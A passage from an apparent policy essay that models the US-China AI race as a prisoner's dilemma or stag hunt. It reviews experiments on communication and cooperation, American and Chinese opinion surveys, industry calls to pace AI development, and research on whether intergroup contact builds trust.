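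Some of this correlation may arise because people who intend to cooperate assume that others will too. But in the simplest theory, expectations should make no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, yet they were just as closely related to behaviour in one-shot games as in repeated ones. Many people apparently prefer to match a partner's cooperation even when exploiting it would earn more, which makes the game a stag hunt for them even though the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

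That would explain why conversation helps so much. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations, and written messages by only 0.46.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites Balliet and an earlier review by Sally, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), as evidence that cooperation rises by an average of 40 percentage points when people can meet and talk. To find out why, the researchers had pairs of people in Amsterdam play a prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0, under one of four conditions.

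| Before choosing, the players | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Did not meet | 21% |
| Met in silence for ten seconds | Slightly higher |
| Talked for two minutes but could not make promises | 43% |
| Talked freely for two minutes | 77% |

Seeing the other person made little difference, so a feeling of closeness doesn't seem to explain the gain. He and colleagues attribute about 74 percent of it to people judging whether their partner would cooperate and 26 percent to their reluctance to break promises. Because most people kept their promises, a promise was also good evidence of what the speaker would do.

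A result like this is hard to apply to governments. Each player in Amsterdam was judging the person who would make the choice. Beijing may overrule a sincere Chinese diplomat, and an American negotiator can't bind the next president, so two minutes of conversation with a sincere negotiator can still reveal very little about what his government will do. Meetings between leaders are closer to the experiment, but leaders have far more practice than most students at concealing their intentions.

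In *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations*, people who discussed the task cooperated more in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, while people who talked about something unrelated did not. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase cooperation, and cooperation fell when people could publicly commit to an action.

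In theory, talk is more likely to work in a stag hunt, and Charness's results supported this. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) also found that communication moved players towards the better equilibrium, but that agreements were fragile when each player had a strict preference about what the other did. Aumann worried about this situation, and the RAND model describes the AI race in the same way. So even if the race is a stag hunt, it appears to be the kind in which promises are least reliable.

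A brief written message had almost no effect in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, while two minutes of free conversation more than tripled cooperation in a similar game in Amsterdam. This suggests that the form of communication matters at least as much as the game. Official statements resemble the written message more than the conversation.

### Partners from other countries

Most participants in laboratory games play with someone from their own university or country. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country and from others. People cooperated more with compatriots even when their decisions were private, and the gap was similar across the countries studied. Favouring one's own nation therefore seems to be a general human tendency rather than a feature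 of any one rivalry. It would lower cooperation between Americans and Chinese even without a dispute over AI, although a player who favours compatriots may still cooperate with foreigners much of the time.

Balliet and Van Lange also compare countries, and report an average correlation between expectations and cooperation of 0.48 in American studies and 0.72 in Japanese ones. China had too few studies to be included, but the correlation was 0.80 in one sample of 171 people there. One sample is too small a basis for concluding that Chinese players rely on expectations more than Americans do, but the American and Chinese results suggest that changing what each side expects could affect behaviour in both countries.

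States also act through groups, which generally cooperate less with each other than individuals do. Balliet and Van Lange found that expectations were less closely related to cooperation between groups (0.43) than between individuals (0.60). Improving one government's expectations of the other might therefore increase cooperation less than experiments with pairs of individuals suggest.

### From students to governments

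Experiments with students and online workers playing for a few pounds are most useful for testing whether a mechanism works at all. Many experiments find that people cooperate more when they expect the game to last longer and when they expect cooperation in return. If these effects were absent, that would count against the theory. Both seem to come largely from incentives that governments also face, so it is reasonable to expect them to work in the same direction for states.

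How large they would be is less clear. Officials consult experts, argue with colleagues and can take months over a decision, which might make them act more like the calculating players in the theory. They also answer to voters or to a party, and may suffer serious political damage if the other side cheats them. That would lower S and make them more cautious about cooperating than a student who stands to lose a few pounds.

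AI models are no substitute for officials in these experiments. Cobben and colleagues gave their scenarios to 15 models, which on average chose the best action for both sides in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent of stag hunts. In the prisoner's dilemmas, individual models ranged from 2 to 98 percent. A simulated negotiation between Washington and Beijing could therefore end very differently depending on which model played.

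Laboratories also can't reproduce the central feature of the AI race, a disaster that might kill everyone. At most, players risk losing the day's earnings. In the models, greater danger makes restraint easier, but in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent had no measurable effect on how often people chose Unsafe. Their opponent's last move apparently did affect that choice. The private risk and the value of a tiny lead may explain this result. But if officials also react more to their rival's last move than to the size of the danger, warnings about AI will slow the race less than the models imply, and visible restraint by the other side will matter more.

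## Surveys and stated aims: what each side expects of the other

In the models, trust is the probability that the other country will show restraint, but pollsters hardly ever ask people to estimate it. They mostly survey the public, asking whether people like the other country, fear AI or want their own country to lead in it. The officials who will decide rarely answer surveys, so evidence about their expectations has to come from plans, speeches and budgets.

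### American opinion

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half said the same about competing with China. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, so it has a stake in that result.

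These questions leave out what China would do in the meantime. When pollsters mention China, support for caution falls but remains substantial. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred ones that allow it. After considering the threat of Chinese leadership, 50 percent still wanted limits and 33 percent wanted the fastest possible development.

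Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off more directly in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. Taken literally, their answers mean they prefer restraining alone (S) to racing together (P), a preference found in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. But they were probably thinking of ordinary regulation, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt.

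Americans also care about leading. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults that used verbal categories instead, in which 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important. That share ranged from 26 percent of people under 30 to 56 percent of those 65 and over. People who want to lead may also want shared rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that respondents who rated American dominance as very important still preferred multinational bodies and public-private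 partnerships to govern AI.

Americans' expectations of China are much gloomier than their views on regulation would suggest:

- In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI.
- Almost eight in ten said China wants to be the dominant world leader, in a May 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council and Ipsos, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026).
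- Asked by American Compass (2026) to choose between two views, 70 percent of 1,000 people said the party controls both China's private companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other. The remaining 30 percent thought it possible to do business with the companies while steering clear of the military.

The first of these comes closest to trust in the sense used here, but it does not mean that Americans think compliance is 26 percent likely. Someone who thinks compliance is 60 percent likely might well say they don't trust the other side to comply. The summary of the question also doesn't mention inspections, which could make an agreement workable with much less trust.

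Feelings about China are a poor guide to these expectations, because a person can stop seeing it as an enemy and still expect it to race. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adults, 35 percent wanted a closer relationship with China and 15 percent wanted a more distant one. Yet 53 percent said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, while 10 percent said they should. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 28 percent called China an enemy, down from 33 percent a year earlier, and 60 percent called it a competitor.

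In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published in January 2019, Americans estimated how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on various problems. The average answers ran from 40 percent for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48 percent for aligning AI with human values. In the running example, trust of 48 percent would be enough for restraint at c = 6 but far too little at c = 3. The comparison is loose because the question was whether both countries could cooperate, and people answered it before the release of ChatGPT and the main American chip controls.

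The same researchers tested whether messages could change people's minds. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and some also read a short news article. An article quoting Elon Musk on the risk of catastrophic war lowered agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 percent. A nationalist article had little effect, as did one that paired the same risk with an appeal to common humanity. Overall, respondents weakly agreed both with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many Americans evidently don't see the two as opposites, although they are opposite moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

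A 2018 Brookings survey, cited by GovAI, found that support for using AI in warfare rises if adversaries are developing it. This is some evidence that people's preferences depend on the rival's conduct, as they would in a stag hunt. It would be more revealing to ask people whether they would still want to race if China had verifiably stopped. Those who said yes would have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

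### Chinese opinion

The fullest Chinese evidence comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults in mainland China in July and September 2025. Seventy-nine percent agreed that the United States is "attempting to contain China's development and rise". Only 13 percent thought the United States wanted healthy competition, and 15 percent thought it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity.

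Respondents also rated how threatening 17 dangers were to China. US-China strategic competition came first, with 60 percent rating the threat high or very high. 44 percent gave such ratings to a technological blockade against China, and 30 percent to uncontrolled AGI and superintelligence, which came thirteenth. If leaders shared these views, they would see a fairly small shared danger and a serious danger from the rival, which favours racing.

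Elite students seem even less worried. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often go on to influential careers. They compared the answers with earlier polls that used similar questions.

| | Chinese respondents | American respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months | 35% of the students; 27% in a Beijing institute's survey about models above GPT-4 | 51% to 61% in three 2023 estimates |
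| Think AI could threaten humanity's survival | 17% of the students | 44% in 2023 (very or somewhat likely) |
| Expect more benefit than harm | 80% of the students; 78% in a 2022 survey | 35% in the same 2022 survey |

The questions, samples and dates differ, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little, but the gaps are all in the same direction. The students did favour cooperation, with 61 percent disagreeing that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" and 26 percent agreeing. Few feared extinction, so they may have been thinking of other dangers, such as surveillance and misinformation, which they ranked among their main concerns.

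Self-censorship could have affected all of these survey results. The students answered anonymously, but had to give their WeChat IDs to collect payment. Corvino and Li note that the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the politically sensitive ones, and that the popular answers matched government policy. The low fear of extinction is harder to attribute to politics, although optimism about AI also suits a government that is promoting it. The Tsinghua survey comes from a university centre that aims to explain China's policy positions abroad, and the survey's figure on containment closely matches the official view.

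Even the trend in Chinese feeling towards the United States is uncertain. The Tsinghua researchers found that favourability rose from 1.85 to 2.38 on a five-point scale between 2024 and 2025. But China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* found that warmth fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed the public between April and June 2025, found that only 17 percent saw the United States as a friend, though a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment.

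Feelings also shift easily. The Tsinghua researchers gave some respondents news reports about US-China trade before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. People who read nothing gave it 41, those who read negative reports 35, positive reports 48 and neutral reports 50. Since ratings differed by up to 15 points after a few articles, small changes in favourability should be read with caution. The rating also measures only how much people like the United States, not whether the articles changed what they expected Washington to do.

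Neither public decides how fast its country develops AI. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, and most Americans want slower AI development, but their government has not adopted that policy. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and that 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. A Chinese analyst who relied on American polls would have predicted a more cautious government than the one in office.

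### Is China racing for AGI?

Many Americans who argue for racing assume that China wants AGI as badly as the leading American laboratories do. Lu Chuanying, a political scientist at Tongji University in Shanghai, disputes this in a collection of Tsinghua essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He points out that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. In his account, the United States concentrates resources on ever more capable models, while China builds computing networks and spreads AI through industry and government.

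Graylin, who worked in the technology industry in both countries for 35 years, makes the most detailed case for this view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He argues that Chinese companies sell "good enough" AI at massive scale and compete fiercely with each other. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. American technology companies have committed over $800 billion a year to AI investment, far more than their Chinese rivals. Beijing requires its companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, and none had reached China when he wrote, according to remarks by the American commerce secretary. A government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have bought them.

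Each of these facts has another explanation. Low spending may reflect export controls and tighter finances more than modest aims. Refusing American chips could be part of a plan to build an independent chip industry for a long competition. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have rented large amounts of computing power abroad. Graylin himself notes that the state can redirect companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and that it has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

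Some Chinese goals are also openly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium cite this as proof that China would not stop. Xi Jinping has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and the government's 2025 AI+ plan calls the technology "a new focus of international competition" (Werbach 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces. He doubts that either country will make concessions on military AI on its own initiative.

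Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under control. The Communist Party's July 2024 plan called for systems to oversee AI safety, and Xi later agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. These statements suggest that Beijing takes some dangers seriously, but a government can supervise AI closely and still develop it as fast as possible.

On balance, wide use of AI better describes China's official strategy, although at least one of its largest companies aims for superintelligence. This distinction is only partly reassuring, because better general models are also useful in factories, chatbots and armies. Lu writes of China's "pathway toward AGI" and denies only that China is "betting exclusively" on frontier models. A country close behind the leading one can also change its aim quickly if its leaders come to believe that AGI is near and decisive.

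If China were interested mainly in wide use of AI, its payoffs would still be different, because it would lose less by coming second if it could adopt the technology later. In the running example, raising the value of second place from 2 to 7 cuts the gain from racing alone from 2.4 to 0.9, before subtracting the danger. China would then be in a stag hunt even at c = 1, though it would need to be 90 percent sure of American restraint to hold back. At c = 3, 30 percent would be enough. But it would still race if it were convinced that the United States would.

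### What "winning" means in Washington

American race language is much blunter. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and, as quoted by RAND, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Werbach contrasts this with the Biden administration, which he thinks treated AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily finish. Biden's officials tried to delay Chinese frontier AI while promoting safe development at home.

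The Trump administration's view of the prize is less clear. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the objective as having American models on American hardware do as much of the world's AI work as possible. That is a contest for market share, much like the one Graylin attributes to China, and it helps explain why the administration has been more willing than its predecessor to do business with Chinese firms. Competing for market share gives a country less reason to skimp on safety, since customers can reject unsafe products and several suppliers can prosper.

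But Chinese readers have grounds for a harsher interpretation. Lu describes a series of American policies, from very large data centres to the use of frontier models in national research programmes, as a concentrated effort to reach AGI. Xiao warns that race language leads policymakers to interpret even precautions as offensive moves. The administration also has domestic reasons for using race language, such as winning support for data centres and opposing regulation. A slogan is easy to adopt, so it is weak evidence of what Washington would do if China held back. The spending and the export controls are better evidence because they are expensive, but a government that expected China to race would adopt them too.

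### The calls to pace the frontier

In 2026, people in the American AI industry began to ask for a way to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate one. According to the statement, each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

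Company heads followed on September 12, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant somewhat less growth.

If the signatories and executives mean what they say, they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which would rule out deadlock, at least for them. To show that they are in a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to say that they would keep to a slower pace once sure that everyone else was doing the same.

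Their sincerity is also open to question. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who argue that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). An executive who endorses a slower pace sacrifices little until the company delays a product or gives up computing power. The employees' statement seems a little more informative because it came from more than a thousand people whose companies profit from speed, but none of them had to stop work.

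Two days after the executives spoke, a headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". That reaction is understandable even if the Americans were sincere, because the companies proposing a slower pace are ahead, and a slowdown that froze current positions would keep them there. To be more convincing to Beijing, an offer would have to require the American companies to give something up or leave China room to catch up in areas that both sides consider safe.

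### Does each side overestimate the other?

Americans seem to overestimate China's progress in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced and only 12 percent said the United States was, although the best American models are months ahead. The gap depends partly on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked about each country separately, 48 percent rated Chinese AI research as above average or the best in the world, and 48 percent said the same of American research. Either way, overestimating China's progress could make a slowdown look more dangerous than it is.

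It is harder to establish whether each side overestimates the other's *will* to race, because that requires comparing one government's predictions with what the other would do if it expected restraint, which nobody has observed. The Chinese belief that the US wants to contain China is at least partly accurate. Change Research found in March 2025 that most American voters supported slowing China's AI development, and export controls do that. But a country that tries to hold a rival back might still accept a joint slowdown, and Chinese observers may underestimate how many Americans would welcome one. Americans who assume that Beijing is racing to build AGI may be mistaking an effort to spread the use of AI for a bid for dominance.

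Such errors would matter most in a stag hunt. Suppose both governments put the danger at c = 3, and the real chance that China would show restraint if the United States did is 85 percent. Restraint then gives the United States an expected payoff of 5.19, slightly better than the 5.04 from racing. But if Washington thinks the chance is 50 percent, it races. This mistake lowers its expected payoff by only 0.15 if China's choice stays the same. If Beijing expects the United States to race and therefore races too, each country gets 3 instead of the 6 it would have received had both shown restraint.

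At c = 1, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, correcting the mistake would change nothing. That case is a real possibility because uncontrolled AI ranked low in the Tsinghua survey, although the leadership may be better informed than the public and more worried.

The trust each side needs also depends on what it expects a victorious rival to do. If Americans came to think that a Chinese lead would be less harmful, they might value second place at 4 instead of 2. At c = 3, the trust they needed would then fall from 80 to 60 percent, even if they were no more confident that China would restrain itself. Learning more about AI may not be enough to change how they see a Chinese lead. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that the worry comes from their general view of China.

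A government can't easily learn from experience that its expectations of the other are mistaken. Qi writes that each side often perceives the other's new military deployments as pressure and responds with at least as much effort. If both governments are racing only because they expect the other to, each will see the other racing, as it predicted.

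## Contact studies: do meetings change expectations?

If each country races mainly because it expects the other to, bringing Americans and Chinese together might help by changing those expectations. But people can come home from a meeting with warmer feelings toward the other side and the same view of what its government will do.

Contact could change how much people like the other side, what they expect it to do, or how they value the possible outcomes. Here, "trust" means only what they expect the other side to do.

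| What contact might change | A question that would measure it | Effect on the United States in the running example at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How warmly do you feel towards Chinese people? | None by itself |
| Predictions | If the United States restrained, how likely is it that China would too? | Restraint becomes the better choice at 80 percent |
| Payoffs | How bad would it be if China came first? | Valuing second place at 4 instead of 2 lowers the trust needed to 60 percent |

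Liking can still matter if it makes a government care what happens to the other country. If Washington valued each unit of China's payoff at a tenth of a unit of its own, the trust it needs at c = 3 would fall from 80 to about 65 percent. At c = 1, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust would be enough unless Washington valued each Chinese unit at more than 0.41 of its own, and few governments care that much about a rival.

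### The contact hypothesis

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact between groups can reduce prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. He warned that casual contact could increase prejudice.

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People with more contact were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21. The correlation was stronger (−0.28) in studies where participants had no choice about contact, which suggests that the link doesn't arise only because tolerant people seek out contact. Programmes designed around Allport's conditions had larger effects, but contact without those conditions was also associated with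 less prejudice.

Most of those studies were surveys, and only about 5 percent were experiments. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) covers only the 27 studies it found that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. The average effect was still large, but it was nearly zero in the three studies whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance. Larger studies also tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published.

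Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) draws on many more preregistered experiments, 41 in all, with 39,623 participants. It counts only the outcomes that the experimenters had named in advance as their main ones.

| Evidence | Average reduction in prejudice, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp's 515 studies | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues' randomised studies | 0.39 |
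| The three of those with analysis plans | 0.02 |
| Lowe's preregistered experiments, contact alone | 0.08 |
| Lowe's preregistered experiments, contact combined with training or other help | 0.13 |

An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a favourable answer from 50 to 54 percent. Lowe also estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would make relations worse.

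In-person contact experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had no larger effects than the rest. Norwegian researchers randomly assigned army recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, which is about as close to Allport's ideal as an experiment can get. Recruits who lived with ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Still, when researchers vary one condition at random, contact usually works better when that condition is met. In a Mexican experiment, supporters of rival parties worked together on a short task. Contact made people more tolerant at first whether or not the partners had equal status, but the effect lasted only when they did.

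For governments, these studies have the further drawback that most of them measure prejudice rather than expectations.

### From the people met to everyone else

A negotiator's good opinion of a counterpart helps only if it extends to the people who will make the decision. Pettigrew and Tropp were optimistic that good opinions extend beyond the individuals who meet. In their data, contact was associated with almost as large a reduction in prejudice towards the whole group (−0.21) as towards the individuals involved (−0.23).

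Later field experiments give much less reason for optimism. Mousa's *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020) studied amateur football teams of Christians who had fled the Islamic State. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Mousa added three players to each team for a two-month league, randomly assigning Muslims to some teams and more Christians to the others. She chose only Muslims who had also fled, partly so that no Christian would have to play alongside a possible collaborator.

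| Outcome for Christians with Muslim teammates | Effect |
|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | Up 13 percentage points |
| Voted to give a Muslim on another team a sportsmanship prize | Up 26 points |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | Up 49 points |
| Used a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable change |
| Attended a mixed social event | No detectable change |
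| Trusted Muslims to receive a cash transfer for them | No improvement |

The cash-transfer question is the closest of these to trust as used here, because it concerns whether someone would behave honestly when they could gain by cheating. Two months of friendly football did not change the answers, even though many players kept training together long afterwards. Lowe found the same pattern in the few experiments that measured both kinds of outcome. Effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the group in general were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met.

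In an exploratory analysis, Mousa found one possible exception. Playing on a successful mixed team increased tolerance towards Muslim strangers, while success alone had little effect. This suggests that a joint project between rivals may do more good if it visibly succeeds.

Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) tested whether changed attitudes spread to other people by putting Lebanese and Syrian young people in Lebanon into mixed or separate classes. As Lowe describes the results, those in mixed classes were less prejudiced two weeks after the programme, but five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The dominant group, the Lebanese, accounted for that drop. Mousa and colleagues found signs that some of them had bad experiences or felt their status was under threat, and no sign that the programme affected parents. If attitudes don't spread from a teenager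 to a parent in the same home, it seems optimistic to expect them to spread from a visiting scientist to a head of government.

The effect of contact also depends on what people do when they meet. In *Types of Contact*, Lowe (2021) assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams, so that some played with members of other castes and others played against them. Teammates formed more friendships across caste lines and favoured their own caste less. Opponents generally had less to do with other castes afterwards. American and Chinese officials are something like teammates when they discuss how to stop an escaped AI system, but they are opponents when they argue over chip exports. This is a reason to hold the two conversations separately, as Xiao recommends.

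### Cooperation without better predictions

Contact can also increase cooperation without changing anyone's predictions. In *Interaction, prejudice and performance*, Burns, Corno and La Ferrara (2015) followed 504 first-year students whom the University of Cape Town had randomly assigned to shared rooms. At the end of the year, the students played a prisoner's dilemma with someone they saw only in a photograph. Each player got 50 rand if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 75 and the other player got 15. White students who had lived with someone of another race were 53 percent more likely to cooperate.

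Defecting earns 25 rand more whatever the partner does, so trust alone could not make cooperation more profitable. The extra cooperation must have had another cause, such as greater concern for the partner or a wish to match the cooperation the students expected. The same white students were 41 percent more likely to belong to voluntary organisations, which suggests that living together had made them more generous generally.

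The finding deserves some caution because only 116 of the students were white. *Interaction, Stereotypes, and Performance* (Corno, La Ferrara and Burns, 2022) also reports less stereotyping and more interracial friendships in its published abstract, but does not mention the game there. Moreover, it seems unlikely that a government would become more generous because some of its citizens had foreign roommates.

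### Exchange students

Studies of contact between countries have the same problems, and also a severe selection problem, because students who go abroad usually like foreign countries already. Jones addressed this in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014) by surveying 571 students at eleven American colleges during one winter break. Half had just returned from a semester abroad, and the other half were about to leave. Both groups had chosen to travel, so the main difference between them was whether they had gone yet.

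Compared with students who were about to go abroad, the returning students felt no warmer towards their host country and thought they had less in common with its people. They were also more nationalistic, but they found the host country less threatening.

| | About to leave | Just returned |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the host culture (out of 100) | 82.3 | 81.5 |
| Trustworthiness of its people (out of 7) | 5.16 | 5.15 |
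| Threat if it became an economic superpower (out of 7) | 3.22 | 2.84 |
| Threat if it had a more advanced military (out of 7) | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| Threat if it developed the next generation of nuclear weapons (out of 7) | 4.26 | 3.63 |

The drops in perceived threat are between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, several times the average effect in Lowe's review. However, they mostly concern payoffs, because the questions were about how threatening a stronger host country would be. That is closer to how bad it would be to come second than to whether the country would keep a promise. Still, a country needs less trust to show restraint when its rival frightens it less.

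Jones also asked students how comfortable they would feel leaving a laptop with a stranger in a café in the host country. The returning students were more comfortable with this, even though they rated the country's people as no more trustworthy in general. They seem to have learned something about how people there behave in a particular situation, so questions about specific conduct may detect changes in trust that general questions miss.

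However, the most popular destinations were Spain, France, Italy and Britain. An American who returns from Madrid unafraid of a more powerful Spain hasn't had to change their mind much. A semester in Beijing might have a different effect, since students would arrive with stronger fears and could find some of them justified.

Carol Atkinson's *Does Soft Power Matter?* (2010) links participation in American student and military exchanges to greater respect for human rights in the countries that sent people. She suggests that the effect depends on how deep the contact is, whether participants feel a sense of community, and whether they later reach positions of influence. The last condition is important for AI because few former exchange students will ever advise a president or a Politburo member. Even when exchanges do lead a government to respect human rights more, it may not become a more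 reliable partner to other countries.

Contact with a rival can also backfire. In *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule*, Yingjie Fan, Jennifer Pan, Zijie Shao and Yiqing Xu report an experiment with Chinese first-year undergraduates in the United States. Students who read racist comments about Chinese people became more supportive of authoritarian rule and less convinced that China needed political reform. The effect was strongest among those most inclined to reject Chinese nationalism. Non-racist criticism of the Chinese government had no such effect.

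The experiment did not measure what the students expected Washington to do. Still, it suggests that hostility can alienate the exchange participants who are most open to the host country, while blunt disagreement about policy may do little harm.

### Leaders face to face

Most contact studies involve people with no say over national policy. When leaders meet, the impressions they form can directly influence their decisions, so passing those impressions on to other people is much less of a problem.

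The political scientist Marcus Holmes argued in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013) that leaders can learn things about each other's intentions in person that they can't learn from letters or intelligence reports. He drew on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch someone else act. On this view, people partly simulate what the other person is doing and feeling, which helps them judge sincerity. Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders who meet can form a bond that lets them take risks they would otherwise refuse. One of his main examples is the relationship between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

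There are good reasons to doubt that leaders can read each other this well. Neuroscientists disagree about how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding other people. People are also poor at spotting lies in laboratory tests. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found that people correctly distinguish lies from truth about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

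Suppose a president does no better than that, and is equally good at recognising truth and lies. If he starts out 50 percent sure of his counterpart and judges him sincere, he should become 54 percent sure. Reaching the 80 percent needed at c = 3 would take about nine such independent judgments in a row. Repeated impressions of the same man aren't independent, since a good liar can fool the same listener every time. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word.

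Holmes could fairly reply that in most of these tests strangers judge short recordings, while leaders may talk for hours, ask follow-up questions and later compare what their counterparts said with what they did. The Amsterdam experiment also suggests that people learn something useful from talking, even for two minutes, but each student there controlled the decision in question.

Leaders often lack that control. In February 1999, Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee travelled to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Wheeler treats the meeting as a case of growing trust between the two men. Within months, their countries were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control. How much Sharif knew of his army's plan is still disputed. An American president might likewise judge Xi Jinping correctly and still be wrong about what a Chinese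 laboratory or military unit was doing.

Successful summits are also poor evidence that meetings create trust, because leaders tend to meet when they already see a chance of agreement. Soviet concessions came during the same years as Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev, so it is hard to say how much of Reagan's growing confidence came from Gorbachev's manner and how much from the concessions.

### The unofficial AI dialogues

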